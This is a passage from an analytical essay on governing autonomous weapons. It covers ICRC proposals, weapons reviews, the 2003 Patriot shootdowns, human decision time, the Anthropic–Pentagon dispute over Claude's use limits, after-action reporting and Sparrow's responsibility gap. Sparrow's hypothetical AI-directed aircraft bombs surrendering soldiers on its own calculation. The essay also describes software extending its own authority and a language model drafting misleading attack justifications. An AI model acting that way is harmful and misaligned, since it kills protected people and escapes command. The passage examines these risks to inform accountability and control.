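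Scale makes these problems worse. A soldier who fails to notice that an enemy is wounded may unlawfully kill one person, but a swarm with the same weakness could kill every wounded soldier on a battlefield. The ICRC warns that this might violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. In its working paper, it also raises concerns about the use of these weapons outside war. Police might buy them, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary, and criminals or terrorists might obtain them. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) predicts that automated force will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it.

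An ICRC expert in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) puts the ethical objection as the reduction of a human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The proposed ban would answer this objection only in part, because a weapon that attacks tanks also kills the people inside them without anyone considering them individually. Anyone who accepts Shany's argument about the choice to spare an enemy should see little difference between an enemy on foot and one behind armour.

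The ICRC can defend the distinction by pointing to earlier treaties. Most states have banned mines that a person sets off, but not mines designed for vehicles. States prohibited blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them on the battlefield, and lasers for use against equipment remain lawful. The ICRC thinks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would likewise work best if states agreed to it before anyone depended on them. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and two weeks later, on 3 December 2026, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, urged states to revisit the ban.

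States that resist new rules have mostly based their arguments on what the law already says. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that at the Group's March session some delegations opposed the language of human control because it does not appear in existing IHL. The United States suggested replacing it with "good faith human judgement and care". These delegations' objection would also apply to the ban on targeting people, since no existing treaty contains a general ban of that kind, although they were not responding to it specifically. Pakistan answered that safeguards should be judged by whether they can meet the challenges of this century, even if the words are not already in the law. The ICRC said that the text should restate existing rules and add measures for the particular problems of these weapons.

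States also disagree about what may be targeted. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some think height, age, gait and similar markers can legitimately help determine whether someone is a combatant. Some also presume that anyone or anything inside a defined area of heavy fighting is a lawful target. A state that holds these views has little reason to accept either of the ICRC's proposals. The United States has also argued that automated information can help attackers hit their intended targets, which would be a reason to allow a weapon wherever it proved more accurate than soldiers.

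The argument from existing law is fair against anyone who claims that IHL already forbids every such weapon, but the ICRC does not quite claim this. It finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of violations. The argument is a weak reason to refuse a new rule, since the treaties on landmines and blinding lasers also prohibited things that the general law had not clearly banned. The claim about accuracy is more serious because it could in principle be true. Nobody can show this for now, because the comparison needs the figures on soldiers' errors that Bo found to be missing.

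## Guarding against failure, misuse and loss of control

Limits on area, time and type of target protect people only if the weapon keeps to them and its users intend it to. A weapon can malfunction or meet conditions its designers never considered. People can also use a weapon that works perfectly for an unlawful purpose. Commanders can gradually hand over more authority than they meant to, until they are formally approving decisions that nobody is really making.

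### Legal review and testing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers of an autonomous weapon must examine its software as well as its warhead, and assess whether the weapon can tell lawful targets from civilian ones where the armed forces intend to use it. The treaty binds only its parties, which do not include the United States. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, who taught law at the US Naval War College, write that the duty arguably applies to other states too. They conclude that existing American procedures for buying, testing and reviewing weapons are enough to keep autonomous ones lawful.

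Each state reviews its own weapons, so a government that badly wants a weapon also judges whether it is lawful. Outsiders may never see the results of the review. The December 2025 draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems only encourages states to exchange their practices voluntarily, while allowing for national security and commercial secrets.

The draft also says that states should test these weapons, including in realistic simulations of the places where they will operate. Showing that errors are rare takes many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes a mistake less than once in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a mistake. For less than once in a million, they need about three million. Even then, the result holds only for encounters like those tested, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

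Software updates add to the work. Under the draft, states should repeat the review after any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. Somebody has to judge whether the impact is significant before new tests have measured it. If a full test takes a month and engineers update the software every week to keep up with enemy countermeasures, the army will always be using a version that nobody has fully tested. It could rerun a large set of recorded cases overnight after each update and keep live trials for bigger changes. This would catch old errors that have returned, but it could easily miss new ones.

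### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air and missile defence system. Its main task during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot performed well in its main task. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. It also shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three people aboard.

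The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including their failure to answer a coded radio signal, IFF (identification friend or foe). Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

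The battery crew had about a minute to decide and could check very little. They sent the IFF signal and got no answer, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

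Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes this safeguard. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, led the Army's internal efforts to make its operators more vigilant after the accidents. On 2 April the radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error engineers later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

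The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command. In that account, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both the second check failed. If interference caused both batteries' errors, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first.

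The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, they had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could be expected to cause deaths. The Board also noted that IFF had performed badly in many prewar exercises and that nobody had fixed it.

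After the second accident the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to ask for permission to shoot at a ballistic missile, though no more ballistic missiles came. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists later improvements, including satellite radios for battalion headquarters and better classification software. The Army also began to train crews on similar incidents and to teach them to question the computer's classifications, though Hawley says it did not make the training much longer.

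The Board's main remedy, more control by operators, is sensible, but a crew can make the same mistake. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Navy had misidentified the target as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to the Marine Corps Times (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group of ships and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that the crew did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

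### Six seconds to decide

Suppose a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 20 seconds before impact. The system needs 6 seconds to track it and the interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach it.

20 − 6 − 8 = 6

So a person has 6 seconds to decide. The table shows how this time changes with the amount of warning, and what happens if four missiles arrive together and one operator has to deal with them in turn.

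| Warning before impact (seconds) | Time for a person (seconds) | Time per missile if four arrive together (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 26 | 6.5 |
| 60 | 46 | 11.5 |

Even someone paying full attention takes about half a second to see a problem and act on it. In the remaining five and a half of the six seconds, an operator can read a label and press a button, but cannot ask another ship what it sees. With so little time, whoever chooses the system's mode largely decides whether it fires. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. An operator who hesitates for six seconds therefore lets the missile through in semi-automatic mode and lets the weapon fire in automatic mode.

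People have to supervise such a weapon mainly before the incoming missile appears. The officer in charge decides when the threat justifies automatic mode, keeps track of airliners and returning aircraft, and switches the mode off before they come within range. These tasks take minutes or hours, so people can do them properly. An operator who can abort the interceptor in flight may have up to eight more seconds, but the extra time helps only if somebody learns something new during it.

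The time a person has to decide also depends on earlier choices. Placing a radar further forward gives a navy more time for judgement as well as for defence. Tracking and interception always take 14 seconds in this example, so doubling the warning from 20 to 40 seconds increases the time for judgement from 6 seconds to 26.

None of this applies to an attack that staff plan over several hours. If they have four hours to prepare a strike on an ammunition depot, a ten-minute check by an officer uses about 4 per cent of the time. The attackers may still want to move faster because speed can bring surprise, but no physical limit forces them to, and they should weigh that advantage against the risk of error. An army that claims to have no time for human approval should be able to show how much time is available and how long approval would take.

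### Stopping a weapon after launch

According to the December draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. A weapon could neutralise itself by disabling its fuse, for example. Because of the "and/or", a state could follow this recommendation by fitting only a timer, and nobody could then stop the weapon before the time ran out.

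A stop command needs a radio link, and armies want autonomy most where the enemy jams radio links, so designers must decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it stops, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, nobody can call it off when refugees come down the road. Stopping is the better default for a drone hunting vehicles near villages, since the attacker mostly loses an opportunity, but if a gun protecting a ship stops, the crew could be killed.

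Self-neutralisation works without a communications link, but it sometimes fails. If an army fires 500 munitions and the mechanism fails in 2 per cent of them, ten will remain dangerous to whoever finds them. An enemy who learns to imitate the stop command could switch the weapons off, so the command needs protection.

### Unlawful orders, theft and police use

Testing cannot prevent a government from using a reliable weapon to commit a crime. The traditional safeguard is the soldier, who has to refuse a manifestly unlawful order because the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court does not accept such an order as a defence for war crimes.

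Autonomous weapons reduce the number of people who could refuse to take part in an attack. Suppose a ruler orders an attack on a crowd, and each person whose help the ruler needs has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If the attack needs twenty soldiers, the chance that at least one refuses is 88 per cent. If it uses autonomous weapons and needs only two technicians, the chance is 19 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but in practice soldiers influence one another a great deal. One refusal may achieve little if the other nineteen soldiers shoot, but it might encourage others to refuse, and it leaves a witness who could report the attack.

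The remaining people must also know enough to recognise a crime, or they cannot carry out their duty to refuse. A technician who loads a file of sensor settings may not know that it describes a crowd. Whoever activates the weapon should therefore see the target profile in plain words, along with the area and purpose of the mission.

Armies can also require two named officers to approve a mission before a weapon will start. This is a good defence against a thief or a soldier acting alone, and it means investigators know whom to question. It is much less effective against a government, which can appoint officers who will approve. The army also has to name deputies in case the two officers are killed or out of reach, and each deputy is another person who could be deceived, bribed or threatened.

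An enemy who captures a weapon may be able to use it against its owner. A weapon that needs a new code every day will soon stop working for a captor who cannot get one, but it will also stop working for its owner if communications fail for more than a day. The code also does not stop a captor from replacing the software and reusing the airframe, camera and explosive.

Owners can also modify weapons. A state might buy drones whose target profile covers only tanks and later add people to it. The supplier can lock the profile, but a state with good engineers could probably break the lock. A repeat legal review helps only if the state conducts it honestly. The December draft would bar states from transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but a drone that can comply when it leaves the factory would pass this test, however easy it is to alter.

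The draft concerns armed conflict, in which a soldier may attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate danger. Under the stricter human rights rules that the ICRC cited, whether police may kill someone depends on what that person is about to do, which no target profile for a class of people could capture. A weapon that passed a military review could still end up with a police force, so a state would need a separate law to prevent that transfer.

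### Who may limit a commander's tools

A supplier can restrict how the armed forces use its product. In 2026, a dispute over such restrictions reached two federal courts. It was between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute began.

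American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Department of War had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. At a meeting in February, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, called the company's concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it.

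Anthropic refused to change its position by the department's deadline. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, writing that decisions on how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, so two courts heard challenges.

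On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair procedure and misused one of the statutes. It found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the model was running in a national security system. It also noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

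The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. sided with the government on the other designation. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the court upheld the designation on 25 September. The judges held by two votes to one that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

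On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026) was still predicting, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, so the September ruling stood at that point.

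These cases concern free speech, fair procedure and procurement, and do not settle who ought to limit a commander's tools. The government can argue that elected leaders and their officers, rather than a company, answer for a war, and that commanders cannot plan if each supplier sets its own list of forbidden missions. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but it can argue that a manufacturer knows best where its product fails, that Anthropic stated its limits before the sale, and that a customer who dislikes them can buy elsewhere.

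It matters whether a supplier sets limits before a sale or can interfere during an operation, because a company that could switch off a weapon during a battle would share command without legal authority to do so. The California court found no such power in this case, but a company also shapes its model before delivery and in each new version, and that influence is harder for a customer to inspect.

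Supplier restrictions are a weak safeguard. Anthropic's limits were only contractual, the company could not see how the department used Claude, and the department could turn to other vendors. Anthropic's warning about reliability may matter more than its restrictions, because a commander who knows that the manufacturer thinks a model unfit for a task has a reason to test it further before relying on it, whatever the contract allows.

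### How authority slips away

The Patriot accidents had a long history. When the Army introduced the system in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles. Upgrades from 1988 onwards allowed Patriot to engage ballistic missiles, which are too fast for an operator to approve each shot. Crews used automatic mode against these missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and in Hawley's account the Army was so pleased with the results that it began to rely on the mode. It then staffed the system with less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral witness, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

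The need for speed justified the automatic mode, and success made using it a habit. In 2003, poor communications left one battery to decide almost alone. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

One safeguard is to let authorisations expire. Automatic mode now continues until the commander decides to stop it. Authority to use it might instead lapse after 12 hours, returning the system to semi-automatic mode unless a named officer renews it. In a 30-day war, though, each battery would need 60 such decisions, and the sixtieth is unlikely to get as much thought as the first. A longer period with a proper review may work better than a short one that needs only a signature.

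Armies could also require new approval when circumstances change. The changes that trigger this requirement should be few and easy to notice, such as a new type of enemy missile, a failed IFF check, the arrival of many friendly aircraft or loss of contact with headquarters. A unit that has lost contact cannot ask for approval, so its orders should specify in advance what it may still do. A cut-off Patriot battery, for example, might keep its authority to engage ballistic missiles but lose its authority to engage anything that could be an aircraft. An enemy could exploit this restriction by jamming the battery's radios and then attacking it with anti-radiation missiles.

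Sub-delegation can move authority a long way down the chain of command without anyone noticing. For example, a brigade commander allows a battalion to use automatic mode, the battalion passes this permission to its batteries, and a battery commander passes it to whoever is on shift. A rule could limit delegation to one step down, to a named person, and forbid software to extend its own authority or pass it to other software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts autonomous weapons among AI agents and argues that no responsible official could approve an agent without measures to bound its authority and allow people to revoke it. It also raises the question of what the chain of command is when agents direct one another. However, a one-step limit would slow a dispersed army, and an officer's death could leave a unit with no authority at all.

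Audits of how often operators overrule the machine can reveal that they are accepting its recommendations out of habit. Suppose operators reject 2 of 500 recommendations, or 0.4 per cent. If a later review finds that only those two were wrong, the operators caught every error. If it finds 25 were wrong, they missed at least 23. Auditors cannot distinguish these cases from the rate alone, so they need an independent check of a sample of recommendations. A change in the rate can still be a warning. If it falls from 5 per cent to 0.4 per cent in three months while the software stays the same, automation bias is one likely reason. Commanders should not set a target for rejections, because operators would meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

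### Control during use and certification before it

Because people supervise automated systems badly, some critics of human control would focus mainly on what happens before a weapon is used. M. L. Cummings, the engineer and former Navy pilot from whom Heller took the idea of certification, made this case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Cummings would require rigorous testing to show that a weapon does better than people in similar circumstances, whereas Heller would require it only to do as well. Cummings would also end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents.

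The evidence against relying on people during an attack is strong. In 1994 two American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. In March 2026 three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting them down by mistake, though the US military had not confirmed this.

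But decisions made in advance can also be wrong, even without time pressure. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists because planners had used faulty maps and the review had missed the error. Cummings accepts this but replies that the line of accountability was at least clear.

Cummings thinks weapons already outperform pilots against buildings and other fixed targets, but wanted people to stay in control for targets that move or appear suddenly, because computer vision was so unreliable in 2019. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, so that conclusion needs new tests. The demand that a weapon be shown to perform better than people under the same conditions does not depend on the state of the technology.

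Certification cannot replace control during use, as the case of Patriot shows. The Army used Patriot's automatic mode, which suited heavy missile attacks, in a sky full of friendly aircraft. A certificate for one setting gives little assurance in another, and only people watching the operation can report that the setting has changed, though they do not need to judge every shot to do so. A certificate for Patriot's self-defence mode could have required classification criteria based on Iraq's own missiles, current IFF codes and a working link to headquarters. The battery that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions, and its crew could have known about the missing link long before the aircraft appeared.

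## Reporting what happened and answering for it

A fault like the one in Patriot's identification equipment stays in a weapon if nobody reports it, or if the person who receives the report does nothing. Reporting is a command duty, even though much of it consists of filling in forms after the fighting, because a commander, unlike a clerk who writes down that a truck burned, can halt the next attack, order an inquiry or explain why the previous one seemed lawful.

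The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* explains that Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent grave breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress them and report them to the competent authorities. Under Article 86 of the same protocol, commanders may themselves face punishment for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures against it.

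The Rome Statute sets a stricter test for military commanders, which is whether they "should have known". In 2009, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, judges of the International Criminal Court interpreted this to mean that commanders have an active duty to find out what their troops are doing, regardless of what information they already have. The court acquitted Bemba on appeal in 2018.

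The legal test for a commander's knowledge affects how carefully a commander will read reports from an autonomous weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, accept that nobody can infer a commander's knowledge from reports that are incomplete, unintelligible or too large to manage. If the test considered only the information a commander had, commanders would be legally safer with reports that nobody could read. The "should have known" test removes most of this advantage. Buchan and Tsagourias read it as requiring commanders to learn what their weapons can and cannot do, and to scrutinise what the weapons send back instead of assuming it is reliable.

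### An ambulance on the valley road

Suppose that a colonel wants to stop army trucks from carrying rockets through a valley.

- 06:00. Analysts watch the road through a surveillance drone and see eleven army trucks and no civilian vehicles.
- 06:30. The colonel launches an autonomous weapon that attacks anything on the road that fits its profile of an army truck. It will stop at 12:30, and she can recall it by radio before then.
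- 09:10. The village clinic telephones headquarters to say that it is sending patients down the road in an ambulance, a former army truck with a red cross on each side. A sergeant in the liaison office types this into the office log and tells nobody.
- 10:05. The weapon's camera records a dusty roof from above. The software matches it to the profile with a score of 94 per cent, and the weapon destroys the ambulance, killing the driver, a nurse and two patients.
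- 10:06. The weapon transmits its report: army truck, destroyed.

Nothing malfunctioned, and the weapon stayed within its area, time limit and target profile. But the colonel's assessment of the road was four hours old, and the law protects medical vehicles.

### What goes into the report

The weapon's log can be better evidence than any witness on some questions. It shows when and where the weapon fired, what the camera recorded, which software version was running, and whether the radio link was working while the colonel could still have recalled the weapon. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes a 2018 British statement that such automatic records might even improve accountability. Britain also wanted a record of who had judged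 the system suitable for a particular theatre or phase of operations, and on what grounds.

People have to write that second record, because the weapon's log will not show why the colonel thought six hours was short enough, how much civilian harm she expected, or whether an analyst had doubts about the traffic. They should preferably write it before the launch, since explanations written afterwards tend to fit whatever happened. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that good records can strengthen accountability, because an audit trail provides evidence for holding a commander responsible and does not excuse the commander.

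The log also doesn't show why the software gave a score of 94 per cent. Bo and colleagues note that with machine learning, investigators can see the system's inputs and outputs, but not necessarily how it got from one to the other. If the army has kept the image and the exact version of the software, though, engineers can add a red cross to the roof in the image, run it again and see whether the score falls. This could show whether the software would have responded to the emblem at all, although it would not fully explain the match.

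| Part of the report | Who or what can draft it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Times, positions, images and commands | Software | An officer from another unit, who looks for gaps |
| Damage and casualties | Software can propose an estimate from images | Someone with a different source, such as a patrol or the clinic |
| Why the attack seemed lawful | The colonel, before the launch | Her superior, with a lawyer |
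| Doubts and warnings | The people who had or received them, including the sergeant | The investigator, in interviews |
| Changes to make before the next use | The colonel and the engineers | The headquarters that authorised the weapon |

Each person should sign for the part they know about, so the colonel signs for her reasons and another officer signs for the damage. Software should leave the reasons blank. A language model could easily write "The commander assessed the road as clear of civilians", which was true at 6:00 but misleading at 10:05, when the attack took place. A tired officer might well sign it, and the file would then contain a justification for the attack that nobody had considered.

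### When the weapon supplies the only account

The weapon attacked the ambulance because its software had classified it as an army truck, so its report repeated the mistake and recorded an attack on an army truck. If the headquarters relies on such reports, a weapon that makes 10 wrong attacks in every 100 will appear to make none. Damage assessment from the air may not correct this, because the wreck of an ambulance converted from an army truck looks much like the wreck of an army truck.

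An army can find such errors by checking some attacks in another way, whether or not anyone has complained. If 10 of 100 attacks were wrong and investigators examine 20 at random, they have about a 90 per cent chance of examining at least one wrong attack. If they examine only five, the chance is 42 per cent. During a battle, investigators may be unable to reach the wrecks, but they can often telephone a hospital, ask aid organisations or read the local news.

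An enemy might also falsify a weapon's account of what happened. Buchan and Tsagourias describe Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. It recorded normal sensor readings, then fed the plant's operators false ones while it made the centrifuges spin too fast. An enemy who broke into a weapon's software could deceive its owners similarly. Stuxnet also could not communicate with the people who had released it, because the plant's network was not connected to the internet. A weapon cut off by enemy jamming may likewise send no report until it returns, and may never send one if it destroys itself in the attack.

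### Who investigates

States differ in how they investigate possible breaches of IHL, and they rarely publish the details. Bo and colleagues describe several types of inquiry, most of which could apply to the ambulance case.

- A post-strike assessment follows every use of force in some armies. It estimates the damage and can lead to compensation.
- A safety investigation looks for technical faults. Here it would find that the weapon had worked as designed.
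- An administrative investigation establishes the facts and can uncover failures that are not crimes, such as a liaison office with no procedure for passing on warnings.
- A criminal investigation looks for individuals to prosecute. States must open one if they suspect a war crime by their own nationals or on their territory.
- An external investigation, by another state, an international court or a UN commission, usually depends on the army's willingness to share its records.

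Critics cited by Bo and colleagues say that internal investigators keep poor records, favour military sources over civilian ones, treat each incident as a separate event, and too readily call harmful incidents accidents. Autonomous weapons could make this worse, since it takes technical knowledge to tell a design defect from a commander's carelessness. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, expects the duty to investigate to fall to a high level of command with access to specialists. That would also take the inquiry away from the colonel.

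The Patriot inquiries traced the loss of the Tornado to particular technical faults, but left it unclear whether anyone had meant to fire at the American jet. A log of that launch could show that the launchers went to "ready", but only the people in the headquarters could say what they had meant by the order.

SIPRI concluded in 2022 that states had barely examined how autonomous weapons would affect their ability to investigate. Digital logs might make investigations easier, while opaque software might make them harder. Bo and colleagues recommend that states set out in advance who is responsible for each decision, so that investigators know where to look. They conclude that a weapon that prevented a state from tracing conduct to people would probably be incompatible with IHL, and that states should not deploy it.

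Paragraph 5 of Box V in the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS provides that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and for acting on them. "Must" is stronger than the "should" that the draft uses for limits on area, time and targets. But the mechanisms are internal, and the text does not require states to preserve logs or publish results. The duty also arises only when an incident may involve a violation. The report "army truck, destroyed" would not suggest one, so an inquiry into the ambulance would probably begin with a complaint from the clinic.

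### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Box V also requires states to ensure individual accountability for the use of these weapons. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that this would be impossible for some weapons. He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He says that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

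Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that killing them would frighten others. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when an artificial intelligence does it.

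The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, those who use it anyway have accepted the risk. Sparrow's more important point is that an autonomous system can learn from experience and make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

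The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, but Sparrow accepts this only for existing weapons. An officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place, and might answer for an unpredictable weapon in the same way. Sparrow argues that a machine that really chooses its own targets is different, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. Blaming the officer therefore becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous.

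The remaining candidate is the machine itself, which people could hold responsible only if they could punish it. Sparrow thinks punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that others find morally compelling. Docking a robot's pay or switching it off would not count unless the robot could suffer. If it could, it would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, so armies would lose one of their main reasons for building it. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this part of the problem the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

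Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but do not understand them well enough to deserve punishment, and whose commanders do not fully control them. An army could assign responsibility to the commanding officer, but it would then risk punishing someone for acts beyond that officer's control. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer.

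Sparrow thought human approval of each attack would avoid the dilemma for a while, but he expected the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links to push armies towards full autonomy. He also saw a version of the problem in decision-support software, since a pilot who fires because the software has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile may not be to blame.

### Blame for the decision to deploy

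Several replies shift the blame from the attack to the earlier decision to use the weapon. Filler argues that nobody can lawfully or ethically use a system they cannot reliably understand in its operating environment, and that the chain of command is culpable if it authorises such use. Filler thus treats unpredictability as a reason for blame, whereas Sparrow treats it as an excuse for the officer. Filler's view seems right for a weapon that its users know to be erratic, just as someone who lets a dangerous animal loose in a street is to blame for the injuries even though they did not choose the victims.

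Sparrow could answer that taking a risk is a lesser wrong than massacring prisoners, so no one would answer for the rest of the wrong. And if a weapon had passed thorough tests and then did something nobody could have foreseen, the commander might not be at fault at all. But Sparrow allows for accidents in which no one is to blame, and objects only to weapons whose nature makes it "typically" impossible to hold anyone responsible. A weapon that rarely did unforeseeable harm would not meet that description. If a weapon caused such harm often, the harm would become foreseeable, as long as someone read the reports.

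Moral blame, however, is not enough for a criminal conviction. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a prosecutor must connect a person to the attack through intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard when the machine behaved unpredictably. Even recklessness, meaning that someone knowingly took an unjustified risk, may not be enough. Buchan and Tsagourias cite an International Criminal Court judgment that leaves recklessness out of the court's general requirements, and Bo and colleagues find that lawyers still dispute whether reckless attacks can be war crimes. They add that failing to take precautions breaches IHL but is not in itself a war crime. People in the gap that Bo describes may therefore have behaved badly without committing any crime.

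Heller thinks critics exaggerate this gap, and compares the machines' mistakes with human ones. A soldier who honestly mistook the ambulance for an army truck would not have intended to attack a medical vehicle, so he would probably escape conviction too. Autonomous weapons therefore did not create the gap, but they could widen it, because one mistaken profile can produce many such attacks and each person involved contributes only a small part.

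State responsibility covers some of what criminal law misses. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation "if the case demands". Nobody has to identify a guilty individual, but there must be a breach of the law. Bo and colleagues report a dispute about whether an unintended attack on civilians violates the rule of distinction. Sparrow also thinks the families are owed a named person to hold responsible, which compensation does not give them.

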